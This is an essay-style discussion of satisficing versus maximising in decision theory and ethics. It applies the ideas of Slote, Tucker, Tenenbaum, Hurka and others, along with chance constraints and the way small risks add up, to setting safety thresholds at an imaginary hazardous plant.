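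A different approach is to judge a habit of ending deliberation by how well it works where people use it. A driver who brakes at the right moment acts rationally even if she has never considered how she decides when to brake. *Metanormative regress* (2024) takes a related view of doubts about rules, arguing that the regress forces us to accept at least one norm that applies to everyone, whatever they believe.

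This approach explains how ordinary people can decide sensibly without an endless chain of reasons. Its weakness is that someone has to find out whether the habit works. Used-car dealers soon learn whether they cut prices too early, but a plant owner who always stops after two safety studies may never learn whether two were enough, because even a dangerous plant can easily run for decades without an accident.

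### Whether satisficing escapes the regress

If maximisers can never finish justifying their deliberations, they might satisfice instead, as the philosopher Jon Elster proposed in 1983. He held that a person should at some point stop deliberating and act, and that it is fully rational to do this by satisficing. Thorstad replies that acting without further thought doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result. A satisficer also has to choose an aspiration level, an order in which to look at the options and a way of adjusting the level, and people often deliberate about all three.

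The plant's owner would face this problem if she had to set her own threshold. To choose between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, she could study what people accept elsewhere, or what the extra £2.30 million for the stricter level would achieve. She would then have to decide how long to study these questions. She could satisfice again and take the first threshold that seemed reasonable, but she would then need a standard for what counts as reasonable.

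The regress ends if she doesn't choose the level at all. She may use 1 in a million because her last plant did, because an engineering code specifies it, or because a regulator requires it. Each of these explains why she stops deliberating, but they don't justify the number equally well. If she is only following a habit, the number may have suited a plant with ten workers and no neighbours. A code is better evidence if its authors studied similar plants, but little better than a habit if they copied the number from an older code.

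An outside authority can also spread the cost of deliberation. If a study of acceptable levels costs £1 million and applies to 200 similar plants, each plant's share is £5,000, whereas an owner working alone would have to pay the full amount. Unlike an owner, the authority doesn't save money by stopping early, so there is less reason to suspect that it found a threshold reasonable because it was cheap.

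These are good reasons to let somebody other than the owner decide when she may stop, but they don't show that the regulator chose the right number. The regulator also had to decide how long to study the question, and may have stopped because of a deadline or a precedent. An owner who complies can reasonably say that she did what the rules required, but the people who work at the plant can still ask whether the rules protect them well enough.

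A maximiser can adopt a stopping point set by someone else in the same way. The regulator could set the value of preventing a death and require a full study only for measures that cost more than £500,000. The owner would then maximise expected utility within those limits, without asking whether they were the best possible. Mongin describes similar routines, in which a person optimises up to a certain level and above it always accepts the result from the level below. These routines end the regress, though he warns that they may be grossly inefficient. The regress therefore gives both maximisers and satisficers a reason to leave some questions unexamined, and it doesn't favour a risk threshold over a calculation of costs and benefits.

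The regress argument also does not favour one threshold over another. A threshold of 1 in 10,000, a threshold of 1 in a million and a rule that the owner should buy no safety equipment would all end her deliberations equally quickly. To choose between them, somebody has to either compare the expected deaths with the cost of preventing them, or explain why the people at risk are entitled to a particular level of protection whatever it costs.

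## Whether it is rational to settle for less than the best

The diner in Schmidtz's cafeteria line takes the first good meal without seeing the rest of the food. But if a regulator knows the price and effect of every safety measure and requires only that risk stay within a fixed limit, she lets the owner choose one design even when both of them know of a better one. Simon did not defend such choices. Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, quotes his view that a firm with several options above its aspiration level "will choose the best of those known to be available".

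The philosopher Michael Slote argued that a rational person may knowingly turn down the best option. His argument applies only if there is a best option. Sometimes every option has a better one, so even someone who wants the best has to settle for less.

### A snack, a wish and a house

In Slote's simplest example, you are at your desk one afternoon, neither hungry nor completely full. A refrigerator next to you contains free chocolate and soft drinks. You would enjoy a snack or a drink, and you are not dieting, busy or worried about spoiling dinner, but you leave the refrigerator shut because you are fine as you are. Many people do this, and few would call it irrational.

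Someone who declines a snack may not regard it as good at that moment. In an example meant to answer this objection, a fairy-tale hero who may have anything he wishes for asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life. He admits that more money would make him better off, but he does not want it.

In the third example, a house seller receives a firm offer from a buyer who does not expect an answer for three or four days. The seller could wait that long for a higher offer at no risk, but he accepts at once because the price is good enough.

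People who settle for less than the best still get what they prefer. Slote denies that this makes them maximisers, because what a person wants can differ from what is good for him. Someone who gives his life for others does what he most wants to do, but nobody concludes that he was pursuing his own greatest good.

Slote limits the argument in a footnote, where he says that a seller with firm offers of both $80,000 and $90,000 need not turn down the higher one. Accepting a firm offer is not "grubbing", as holding out for more money may be, and the seller can never be sure that he won't need the extra $10,000. This concession matters a great deal for anyone who hopes to defend risk thresholds in the same way, because an owner who has two designs in front of her and knows which is safer resembles the seller with two firm offers.

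### Pettit's demand for a reason

In *Satisficing consequentialism*, Pettit and Slote (1984) debated whether it is rational to settle for less than the best. Pettit accepted that there can be good reasons for a policy of satisficing, but held that the policy is irrational without one. He argued that someone who could have great wealth has a reason to choose a comfortable income, because it is good enough, but no reason to choose it over great wealth, which is good enough too.

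Slote replies, first, that people often choose rationally without a reason to prefer what they choose. Otherwise they would end up like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good bales of hay. Second, a moderate person does have a reason to refuse great wealth, namely that it is much more than she needs. This reason will not persuade a maximiser, but reasons to help others are also real even though they do not move a selfish person.

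The donkey example does not help much, because the donkey's bales are equally good and the hero's options are not. The other reply is stronger, but it partly concedes the point. If "more than I need" is a reason to take less, then the moderate person has the kind of reason that Pettit asked for, and the remaining dispute is whether it is a good one.

*We Are Optimizers*, a paper that argues against satisficing of this kind, uses a version of the house sale in which the seller cares only about the price. He has five firm offers, each 20% higher than the one before. If the lowest is £100,000, the fourth is £172,800 and the fifth is £207,360. Suppose he takes the fourth. He turned down the third because the fourth was higher, but the fifth is higher still. He might explain that the fourth buyer is a friend. In that case the friendship is worth at least £34,560 to him, and he has chosen the best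 option after all.

The paper treats other supposed examples of satisficing in the same way. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan described staying on the Italian Riviera when she could have gone on to Rome and been happier there. Suppose she has seven days left, and a day is worth 10 units of happiness on the Riviera and 12 in Rome. If the journey takes a day and the trouble of travelling takes away 2 units, going to Rome is worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70 units, the same as staying (7 × 10). An observer therefore cannot tell from her behaviour whether she was satisficing.

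Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, mentions that Slote later changed his mind. Other philosophers have since tried to defend the position more carefully.

### Settling for less with and without a competing reason

Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, argues that the two sides have partly misunderstood each other. Someone "submaximises" if she chooses an option when she had a better one. Tucker calls this motivated submaximisation when she does it because something else matters to her, such as a promise or her family. Few dispute that this can be reasonable. He lists four common motives: no best option exists, the person has special ties to someone, the goods at stake are hard to compare, or the best option would violate someone's rights.

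A satisficer in Tucker's strict sense wants a certain amount of something and no more. She wants that amount for its own sake, and she takes the worse option because it provides that amount.

The owner of the imaginary plant could stop at a yearly risk of 1 in a million for either of two reasons. If she refuses the next safety measure because it costs too much, she has a competing reason. If the measure is free and she refuses it because 1 in a million is good enough, she is satisficing strictly. People who defend risk thresholds usually mention cost, so most of their arguments support only the first refusal. According to Tucker, the same is true of nearly all published defences of satisficing, including Slote's. For example, *The plausibility of satisficing and the role of good in ordinary thought* (van Roojen, 2004) defends settling for less only on the condition that some of our reasons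 for acting have nothing to do with promoting value.

The main objection to strict satisficing is that a person always has some reason to choose a better option over a worse one, and that if she has a reason to choose an option, she may decline it only if something counts against it. Tucker accepts the first claim but rejects the second. The pain of an operation makes it wrong to have the operation unless something counts in its favour, such as saving the patient's life. The pleasure of a snack, however, makes it reasonable to eat the snack without making it unreasonable to leave it. He suggests that until a person's life is going well, it is unreasonable for her to decline an improvement to it unless something counts against the improvement. After that, it is reasonable for her to accept further improvements but not unreasonable to decline them.

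This makes the house seller's choice consistent. If the third offer was too low and the fourth was enough, he had to prefer the fourth to the third, but he did not have to prefer the fifth to the fourth, though he could. Tucker, however, claims only to have answered the objections, and says that a positive argument for satisficing "must wait for another day".

### Enough singing and enough training

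Tenenbaum thinks that defenders of satisficing face a dilemma. A general permission to take anything good enough is implausible, because it would let a shopper choose the worse of two ice creams that cost the same and are equally fattening. It would also let a house seller who has written offers of both $150,000 and $160,000 accept the lower one.

The alternative is to permit satisficing only in special circumstances, such as when a seller would have to endure months of anxiety to get a better price. But a maximiser can agree, because she weighs the anxiety against the higher price and can conclude that accepting a good enough price is best for the seller's life as a whole.

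Tenenbaum's own defence starts from vague long-term aims. Mary wants to run a marathon, and she also loves singing. At any moment she would rather sing for another second than go out to train, and one second makes no difference to her chances of finishing the race. But if she always sings for another second, she never trains. She then fails at something she cares about more than all that singing, even though no single choice was a mistake.

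Mary cannot solve this by working out the most singing she can do and still run a marathon, because there is no such amount. Whatever amount she considers, a little more would do no harm. She can only aim to do enough training and enough singing. This would be true even if she could calculate perfectly, whereas Simon's satisficer settles for enough because of limited brainpower.

Maintenance at a dangerous plant is rather similar. Delaying a relief valve inspection by an hour makes no detectable difference to safety, and a manager usually has something more urgent to do. A manager who reasons like this every hour never inspects the valve. She does better if she aims to inspect it often enough.

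The argument gives less support to a threshold of 1 in a million. Tenenbaum says his view is incompatible with any precise threshold, because the aims are vague. The argument also doesn't apply to the imaginary plant, where the owner can put a price on everything and so has a best amount to spend. A regulator may still want an exact number so that inspectors can check whether a plant meets it, but that reason has nothing to do with whether it is rational to settle for less.

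### Good enough in itself, or close to the best

Hurka's *Satisficing and Substantive Values* distinguishes two kinds of rule for what counts as "good enough". An absolute rule sets a fixed level that every outcome must reach, while a comparative rule requires an outcome reasonably close to the best available. A risk threshold is an absolute rule. A comparative rule might require the owner to achieve at least 90% of the risk reduction possible for her.

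| Present yearly risk | Lowest risk available | Absolute rule: reach 1 in a million | Comparative rule: 90% of the possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000, the best she can do | About 1 in 9,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | No reduction | About 1 in 5 million |

The table assumes that the plant has to run. The absolute rule is stricter than the comparative rule when the plant is dangerous, but less strict when it is already safe.

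Hurka rejects the comparative rule because it would let you relieve only a reasonable share of a man's intense pain, even if you could relieve all of it at no cost. He finds the absolute rule attractive for happiness. A bystander has no duty to bring chocolate to someone who is already content, though she would have to help if he were miserable. But he finds it unattractive for achievement. Bach could have passed any ordinary standard of musical achievement with little effort, and it is implausible that his duty to develop his talent would have ended there.

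Whether "enough" is a sensible aim therefore depends on what there is enough of. Even if the workers at a plant are perfectly content, preventing an accident saves them from losing everything they have, which is closer to relieving the man's pain than to giving someone a little extra pleasure by bringing them chocolate. So Hurka's reasons for accepting an absolute standard of happiness don't support an absolute standard of risk.

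### A free measure that would save lives

The philosophers Tim Mulgan, in *How Satisficers Get Away with Murder* (2001), and Ben Bradley, in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), raised a harsher objection to satisficing as a theory of right and wrong. Bradley objected that it allows an agent to prevent good outcomes gratuitously. Suppose a rule counts an outcome as good enough if at least 90 of 100 people survive. If all 100 would survive without anyone's help, the rule allows an agent to kill ten of them for no reason.

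The same objection applies to risk. Suppose the regulator's threshold for the imaginary plant is 1 in 10,000 a year, which the plant just meets. The plant is expected to cause 0.5 deaths over its life. A supplier offers the owner a valve that would halve the risk, costs nothing to buy, fit or maintain, and has no side effects. Accepting it would prevent 0.25 expected deaths, but the threshold lets her refuse. It also lets the owner of a much safer plant disable a working valve for no reason, as long as the risk stays within the limit. An owner who maximises either expected utility or safety must accept the free valve and leave the working one alone.

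Nothing is completely free, but a small cost makes little difference. If the valve costs £10, the owner can prevent deaths at £40 each, and the threshold still lets her refuse.

Many defenders of satisficing permit an agent to do less than the best only when doing the best would be too demanding. On this view the owner must accept the free valve, and presumably the £10 valve as well, but may refuse at some higher price. To find that price, she has to compare the cost of the valve with the deaths it would prevent, and a pure threshold was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary.

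Another reply is to add a separate rule against harming people. That rule forbids killing the ten and probably forbids disabling the working valve. It is less clear whether the rule forbids refusing the new one. The owner might say that she is only declining to provide an extra benefit. The workers could answer that she built the plant and exposed them to its dangers, so reducing the danger is not a favour.

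Tucker replies to Bradley that the satisficer does have a reason for her choice. If she can have either 9 million units of well-being or 9 million and one, the 9 million units are an excellent reason to take the smaller amount, and a reason to take one option is also a reason to leave the other. He compares this with a person who can give the same benefit to either Joe or Jack. The size of the benefit justifies choosing Joe and therefore not choosing Jack, and it would equally have justified choosing Jack instead.

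This reply works better for well-being than for the valve. One extra unit of well-being on top of 9 million is easy to forgo. But if a worker's widow asks why the plant's owner refused a free valve, the owner can truthfully say that the plant was already very safe without explaining why she refused to make it safer.

A more modest defence of thresholds avoids the objection. An inspector might enforce a limit of 1 in 10,000 without implying that every owner who meets it has done all she should. The owner who refuses the free valve would then comply with the regulation but still act wrongly. This is a sensible view of regulation, but it means the threshold alone does not determine which risks are acceptable, since the owner still ought to reduce hers.

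### One's own good and other people's risks

Slote's examples mostly concern people who give up something of their own. He thinks ordinary morality gives us a similar freedom to do others a lesser good, even when we could do them a greater one without any sacrifice. But he limits this to cases where we violate no moral restriction on how we treat them. Many people think morality restricts the very act of imposing a danger on someone.

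The person who leaves the snack in the refrigerator also bears the loss herself, whereas the owner who refuses the valve makes her workers bear it. Only the person with the need can give "more than I need" as a reason. If all 100 workers knew about the valve and chose to do without it, their decision would at least resemble Slote's cases, though it would be strange.

Another difference would remain even if the owner were the only person at risk. The hero who wishes for a comfortable income gets one, but a person whose risk is 1 in a million gets only a very good chance of a satisfactory outcome, and if the accident happens she does not have enough of anything. It may still be reasonable for her to accept the risk, but she needs a reason, such as her wages or the cost of reducing it. If the valve is free, she can't give cost as a reason.

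### When every option has a better one

So far the owner has known which option was best, but some choices have no best option. In *How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?* (1983), the philosopher John Pollock imagined a wine that improves forever and an immortal owner who must decide when to drink it. Whenever he considers opening the bottle, he would do better to wait, but if he always waits, he never drinks it.

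Slote's fairy tale has a similar structure if the wish has no upper limit, because the hero could always have named a larger sum. Slote remarks that someone who can wish for anything, and is unsure how much good more money would do him, has to satisfice, whichever sum he chooses. The only exception might be a person who can wish for his own greatest well-being.

Muñoz's *Infinite Options, Intransitive Value, and Supererogation* also describes two such cases with moral stakes. In one, devised by Blake Barley, you can set a dial to any number from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 or 1 brings disaster, but in between, higher settings bring better results. In the other, from Christoph Fehige, John can save any whole number of people from starvation by saying that number.

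A rule of choosing the best option gives no guidance in either case. Muñoz points out that it does not even exclude the two disastrous settings. Philosophers have proposed several repairs since the 1960s, but none is generally accepted.

Tucker, in *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)*, reports two opposed views about what a person should do when no best option exists. Roy Sorensen argued in 2006 that every choice is then irrational. Whatever number John speaks, he could have saved more people by speaking a larger one, and had no reason not to. Most philosophers who have discussed such cases, including Pollock and Schmidtz, think he may choose some very large number even though the exact number is arbitrary.

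Tucker sides with the majority. If a genie offers someone any level of well-being she names, she does much better to name a very high level than to refuse. If she aims to make her life go as well as possible, naming a high level is the best way to pursue that aim. She could always name a higher level, but it does not follow that doing so would always be more rational.

This seems right as advice, though Sorensen can accept most of it. He could say that John acts less irrationally if he saves a billion people than if he saves three. The two sides would then recommend the same thing and disagree about whether to call it irrational. The majority view has the advantage of not blaming John for failing to name the largest number, which is impossible because there isn't one.

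### What makes one stopping place better than another

John does better by saving a billion people than by saving a million, but he is no closer to the best, because in either case there is no limit to how many more he could have saved.

The imaginary plant's accident probability, by contrast, has no minimum but has a limit of zero, so the owner can calculate how much she gives up by stopping. If she stops at £2.30 million, 0.5 expected deaths remain, and further spending could not prevent more than that. At £6.91 million the most she could still prevent is 0.005 expected deaths, and at £20 million it is about 1 in 100 million.

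She can use this to repair the rule that she must choose the safest option. The repaired rule forbids an option only if some other option would prevent more than, say, 0.005 further deaths. She may now stop at £6.91 million even though no safest option exists. But she has ended up with a threshold of 1 in a million, and she has to explain why she chose 0.005. Jitendranath (2024), in *Optimization and Beyond*, dismisses threshold views, saying that nobody can specify the level without being arbitrary.

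That is too strong as a general claim, because the money or effort required can provide a reason for choosing one level over another. When the owner includes the price of safety and the value of preventing a death, she has a best option again, at £2.30 million. John would have one too if saying long numbers took effort. He could add digits until the next one was no longer worth the effort, although with so many lives at stake that might take a long time. The problem of endless improvement arises when each improvement requires no money or effort, or when the rule ignores what is required.

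Someone who rejects all such trade-offs can still rule out stopping places that leave a great deal undone, and she can say that stopping later is better than stopping earlier. She cannot explain why she stopped at exactly £6.91 million and not £6.92 million, but perhaps she does not need to, because the difference between them is about 0.00005 expected deaths.

### Short lists that have no best option

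An option is best if it is at least as good as every other. A finite list, even one of only three options, can also lack a best one, either because the chooser's ranking is faulty or because it is incomplete. Jitendranath studies both cases.

The ranking may be circular. Suppose three inspectors vote on three designs for the plant, and their orders of preference are ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Jitendranath argues that the chooser may treat designs in such a cycle as equally good and take any of them.

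Alternatively, the ranking may have gaps. One design may protect the workers better and another the neighbours, and the owner may be unable to say which is better overall. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that a person in this position may choose any option that is not worse than another on the list. Jitendranath disagrees, because Sen's rule would give a justified choice to Sophie, the prisoner whom a Nazi guard forces to choose which of her two children will live, and he thinks she obviously has none.

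The example may show less than he thinks. Sophie's situation is terrible whichever child she saves, but a decision can be agonising and still permissible, and she might be justified in saving one child since otherwise both could die. If so, Sen's rule also lets the owner choose either design, though the people her choice leaves less safe could fairly ask why the ranking left the two designs uncompared.

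Neither rule helps when options improve endlessly. Sen's rule allows an option only if no other is better, and in John's case there is always a better number. The rule for circles fails too, because the numbers rise forever and never return to where they started.

### Endless improvement in practice

Engineers usually choose from finite lists of measures, but some safety decisions involve a continuous range. A railway's choice of train speed is like Barley's dial with the numbers reversed. The railway can choose any speed above zero, since a speed of zero means having no trains. If a slower train is always less likely to derail, there is no safest speed.

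In practice, railways can choose a speed limit without trouble, even though a slower train would always be safer. They set limits in steps of a few miles an hour, and a driver could not hold a train to a finer limit anyway. More importantly, no railway has had to consider whether half a mile an hour is safe enough, because everyone takes delay into account at much higher speeds.

Pollock's wine is closer to a problem that owners do face. Next year's design will probably be a little safer than this year's, so there may always be a case for waiting. If the new plant would replace a more dangerous one, the owner can set an opening date in advance, like the house seller with a deadline. Almost any reasonable date is better for the people living beside the old plant than endless delay, even if a later date would always allow a slightly safer design.

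## What a risk threshold ignores, and how small risks add up

Regulators usually define the point at which plants may stop reducing risk as a maximum probability of harm. The owner's obligations then depend on the rule that uses this number. Suppose every option either succeeds or fails, and L is the highest probability of failure the regulator permits.

- Under a pass-fail rule, the owner may choose any option whose probability of failure is no higher than L.
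- Under a chance constraint, she must choose, among the options that pass, the one that is best on other grounds such as cost.
- Under a target rule, there is no L, and she must choose the option with the highest probability of success.

At the imaginary plant, success means a year without an accident. If L is 1 in a million, the owner meets the threshold by spending at least £6.91 million. Under a chance constraint she must spend exactly £6.91 million, assuming that cost is the only other consideration. Under a target rule she must make an accident as unlikely as possible, which is safety maximisation, so she never stops spending. If the target also covers money, so that success means no accident and a bill of at most £8 million, she spends £8 million and stops.

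### Safety first

In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed a target rule for investors, which he called "safety first". An investor names a disaster level of wealth and chooses the investments least likely to leave her below it. *Withdrawal Success Optimization* (2023) applies the rule to people who pay into a fund and later draw on it. Here the disaster level is zero, so the best portfolio is the one most likely to last through all the planned withdrawals.

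According to the abstract of Browne's *The Risks and Rewards of Minimizing Shortfall Probability* (1999), Roy based his criterion on Chebyshev's inequality, which requires only the average result, m, and the standard deviation, s, a measure of how widely results vary. If the disaster level d is below the average, the probability of falling below d is at most s²/(m − d)². The investor minimises this bound by choosing the portfolio with the largest value of (m − d)/s.

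Suppose the plant's owner will need £10 million to demolish it at the end of its life and can save in either of two funds. The last three rows assume that results follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

| | Cautious fund | Bold fund |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | £12 million | £16 million |
| Standard deviation | £1 million | £4 million |
| (m − d)/s | 2 | 1.5 |
| Chebyshev's ceiling on the probability of a shortfall | 25% | 44% |
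| Probability of a shortfall | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Amount reached with 95% probability | £10.4 million | £9.4 million |
| Amount reached with 60% probability | £11.7 million | £15.0 million |

Safety first favours the cautious fund, although the bold one yields £4 million more on average. In 1963 Shinji Kataoka proposed a model in which the investor fixes a probability rather than an amount, and chooses the portfolio that reaches the highest amount with that probability. She then prefers the cautious fund at 95% and the bold one at 60%. *Chain of Antichains* (2018), a paper on digital ledgers, uses his model to choose a mix of currencies.

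Kataoka's model contains a chance constraint, a term that goes back to a 1959 paper by Abraham Charnes and William Cooper. *Maximizing Utility of Consumption Subject to a Constraint* (2012) gives another example, in which people maximise the utility of their spending while keeping the probability of lifetime ruin below a cap.

### A target of at most five deaths

Suppose a dam is failing. Officials can release water now, which will certainly kill ten people downstream, or they can try to hold the dam, with a 50% chance that nobody dies and a 50% chance that 1,000 people do. Their target is at most five deaths.

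Officials who follow a target rule will try to hold the dam, because that gives them a 50% chance of meeting the target, while releasing the water gives them none. They therefore accept 500 expected deaths to avoid 10. Under this rule, it makes no difference how far they miss the target, but if six people die, it still matters whether another 994 do. In some other cases, a near miss is worthless. For example, someone who has £500 and will die tonight without a £1,000 operation may sensibly bet it all at even odds.

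The officials' choice maximises expected utility if success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, because expected utility then equals the probability of success. *Utility-Probability Duality* represents an aspiration level in this way, as a utility function with a single step.

The translation also works in the other direction, as Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996) showed in *Expected Utility Without Utility*. Suppose the officials do not know how many deaths would be too many, and consider every maximum from 0 to 1,000 equally likely. Ten deaths would then have a 99% chance of meeting the target. Zero deaths would certainly meet it and 1,000 would certainly miss it, so holding the dam has a 50% chance of success, and the officials release the water. They would get the same figures, 0.99 and 0.5, as expected utilities if they gave zero deaths a utility of 1 and subtracted a thousandth for each death.

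This works for any utility function that rises as results improve and has both an upper and a lower limit. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, such a function has the form of a probability distribution for an uncertain target T, and U(x) becomes the probability that a result x is good enough. For an option X,

EU(X) = Σ P(X = x) × P(x meets T) = P(X meets T)

Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, proved a similar result for Savage's version of the theory, in which people supply their own probabilities. If a person's choices obey Savage's axioms, no observer can tell from them whether she is maximising expected utility or her chance of meeting an uncertain target.

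Bordley and LiCalzi think people may find targets easier to understand than utilities. An investor who thinks her target is more likely to be low than high will be averse to risk, because the first few thousand pounds add most to her chance of meeting it. If her target is probably close to what she already has, she will be cautious about gains but will gamble to avoid losses, a pattern psychologists often observe.

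However, the target must be independent of the option. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of two share portfolios that earn the same return, one when inflation is high and the other when it is low. That return may be good enough when inflation is low but not when it is high, and a single utility for each return cannot express this. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* also found that the equivalence always holds for one quantity, such as money, but sometimes fails for several. A plant's owner cares about at least deaths and money, so she cannot assume that it holds.

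Even so, there is little opposition between aiming at a target and maximising expected utility. The disagreement is about how quickly utility falls as results get worse, and few people would defend a utility function that stays flat from six deaths to a thousand.

### Why a cap on probability is different

A chance constraint is harder to reconcile with expected utility. If the limit is 1 in a million, the owner must refuse to let the risk rise from 1.0 to 1.1 in a million, however much money that would save, but must let it rise from 0.1 to 1.0 in a million to save £1. Someone who maximises expected utility cannot do both, because if an extra 0.1 in a million outweighs any saving, an extra 0.9 in a million outweighs £1.

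For any one plant, the owner can still work out the price per death that would have led her to spend the same amount. That price depends heavily on how many people the accident would kill. The table shows the price for different numbers of people, using the plant's formula and its limit of 1 in a million.

| People killed in an accident | Price per death implied by the limit | Best spending at £2 million per death |
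|---|---|---|
| 10 | £2 billion | £0 |
| 100 | £200 million | £2.30 million |
| 10,000 | £2 million | £6.91 million |
| 100,000 | £200,000 | £9.21 million |

The chance constraint requires £6.91 million at each of these plants. A limit on the probability of an accident does not account for its size, so a regulator who applies the same limit to all plants protects people at small plants at enormous expense and people at very large plants too little. She could set stricter limits for larger accidents, but she would have to compare the accidents to decide how much stricter the limits should be.

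A strong priority for survival might justify the cap anyway. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) observes that theories in this tradition, including Roy's, treat this priority as an assumption about people's preferences. Someone who does not share the preference will want a reason for it.

### Counting the size of a miss

A decision rule can include a target and still distinguish a near miss from a disaster. In 2009, Haim Levy and Moshe Levy proposed that investors maximise a weighted average of ordinary expected utility and the probability of staying above the disaster level. If the officials at the dam use the utilities above, holding the dam scores 0.5 for both expected utility and the probability of meeting the target, while releasing the water scores 0.99 for expected utility and 0 for the target. They release the water if expected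 utility has slightly more than half the weight.

Brown and Sim (2009), in *Satisficing Measures for Analysis of Risky Positions*, developed a different approach. They score each option by how well it can be relied on to reach the target. Huang (2018), in *Data-driven satisficing measure and ranking*, sets out the four conditions that a score must meet:

1. An option that is certain to reach the target gets the highest score.
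2. An option that is certain to miss it gets 0.
3. An option that does at least as well as another in every case does not get a lower score.
4. Adding a vanishingly small bonus to an option does not make its score jump.

The probability of success meets these conditions, but so do scores that account for how large a miss could be. One such score uses the average of the worst outcomes, which financiers call conditional value-at-risk. The score is 1 minus the smallest share of worst cases whose average meets the target. Suppose the target is at most five deaths, and an option has a 1% chance of causing 50 deaths and otherwise causes none. The worst 10% of cases consists of that 1% and another 9% with no deaths, so it averages five deaths. Any smaller share would average more than five, so the option scores 0.90.

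| Option | Probability of at most 5 deaths | Score from the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of 6 deaths, otherwise none | 99% | 0.988 |
| 1% chance of 50 deaths, otherwise none | 99% | 0.90 |
| 1% chance of 400 deaths, otherwise none | 99% | 0.20 |
| Even chance of 0 or 1,000 deaths | 50% | 0 |
| 10 deaths for certain | 0% | 0 |

Someone who looked only at the probability of success could not choose between the first three options. The new score distinguishes between them and also removes the reason to gamble at the dam. But the officials still have no reason to release the water, since both of their options now score 0. The second condition requires every score of this kind to give 0 to an option that is certain to result in ten deaths.

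The officials can break the tie by using more than one target. In a follow-up, *Aspirational Preferences and Their Representation by Risk Measures*, Brown, De Giorgi and Sim let the target vary with the level of the score. For example, the officials might rank options first by a target of five deaths, then 20, then 100. Releasing the water is certain to meet the target of 20, while holding the dam averages 500 deaths and fails all three. The more targets the officials add, the closer they come to an ordinary scale of better and worse results.

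### A thousand risks of 1 in a million

A threshold for each source of danger also ignores the other sources. If a person lives with a thousand independent dangers, each with a 1 in a million chance of killing her this year, her chance of dying from at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000 = 0.0009995

or about 1 in 1,000. Every one of the thousand operators can truthfully say that he kept to the limit.

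The US National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* warned that people who proposed ignoring very small risks had paid too little attention to how those risks add up. It gave the example of drinking water containing hundreds of chemicals, none of which causes a cancer risk above 1 in 10 million a year. With 300 chemicals at that level, the combined yearly risk is about 1 in 33,000. Whether the water passes depends on whether the regulator applies the limit to each chemical or to the water as a whole.

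An operator can exploit the same choice. Suppose the imaginary plant has ten tanks, and each has a 1 in a million yearly chance of exploding and killing everyone. The plant's total risk is about 1 in 100,000 a year, so the plant fails the threshold. If its owner transfers each tank to a separate company, all ten companies pass. By the plant's formula, she avoids £2.30 million of safety spending without making her workers any safer.

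Regulators can forbid such splits by treating everything on one site, or under one owner, as a single plant. But then a company might move half its tanks across the road or sell them to somebody else. The limit must also specify a time period. A yearly risk of 1 in a million is about 1 in 20,000 over the plant's 50 years, so a limit of 1 in a million is fifty times stricter if it covers the plant's whole life than if it covers each year.

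A calculation of expected deaths avoids this problem. If ten tanks each have 0.005 expected deaths over 50 years, the total is 0.05, however many companies own them. Adding a safety device to one tank is worth the same before and after the tanks are split between companies.

### Two skiers and one bullet

Philosophers have found the same difficulty in moral rules that allow no exceptions. Suppose it is always wrong to kill an innocent person. Almost any act has some tiny chance of killing someone innocent, so the rule cannot sensibly forbid every act that carries such a chance. The obvious answer is to forbid an act only if that chance is above some limit.

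Jackson and Smith (2006) attacked this answer in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* with a story about two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. Under your moral theory, you should shoot a skier who intends to kill, but you must never shoot one who is unaware of the danger. You cannot tell whether either skier intends to kill.

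Suppose the limit is 10%, and each of two skiers independently has a 6% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one alone. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 2 × 0.06 − 0.06² ≈ 11.6%, so apparently you may not shoot both.

A defender of the limit could say that we should judge each shot separately. Jackson and Smith then suppose that you can hit both skiers with one bullet. That shot is a single act with an 11.6% chance of killing someone innocent, so the limit forbids it, although it permits you to kill the same two people with two bullets. In a later paper, *The Implementation Problem for Deontology* (2016), they also objected that any particular limit is arbitrary.

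Tarsney answers both objections in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. To address the charge of arbitrariness, he imagines having tickets to a big game and half remembering a promise to help a friend paint her house. He assumes that keeping a promise is better than any pleasure and breaking one is worse than any boredom. If it is at least 50% likely that he made the promise, then helping the friend is at least as likely as going to the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some. Tarsney argues that nobody could then have a good reason to choose the game. The 50% threshold therefore follows from the structure of the choice, at least in simple cases.

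The threshold also allows far too much risk of serious harm. Tarsney agrees that a judge should not disregard a 49% chance that the person she is punishing is innocent, and he leaves room for stricter principles. In the case of the skiers, he says you may shoot because you face two choices, even if you carry out both with one bullet. But if the only shot available would hit both skiers, you face one choice and may not shoot. Whether you may fire the first bullet then depends on whether you could use a second, which you would never fire. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive.

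The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a way to handle such rules with expected utility. Suppose that saving any number of lives adds at most 100 units of utility, and that killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. Nobody may then kill an innocent person for certain, whatever the benefit, but one may run a risk of up to 10% to save enough people. The number of bullets makes no difference, since the possible outcomes are the same. This approach gives up the fixed limit below which any risk is acceptable, because how much risk is acceptable now depends on how much good it does.

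### Risks too small to count

Some people would keep thresholds only for deciding which risks deserve any attention. Lawyers and risk analysts call a negligible risk *de minimis*, from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

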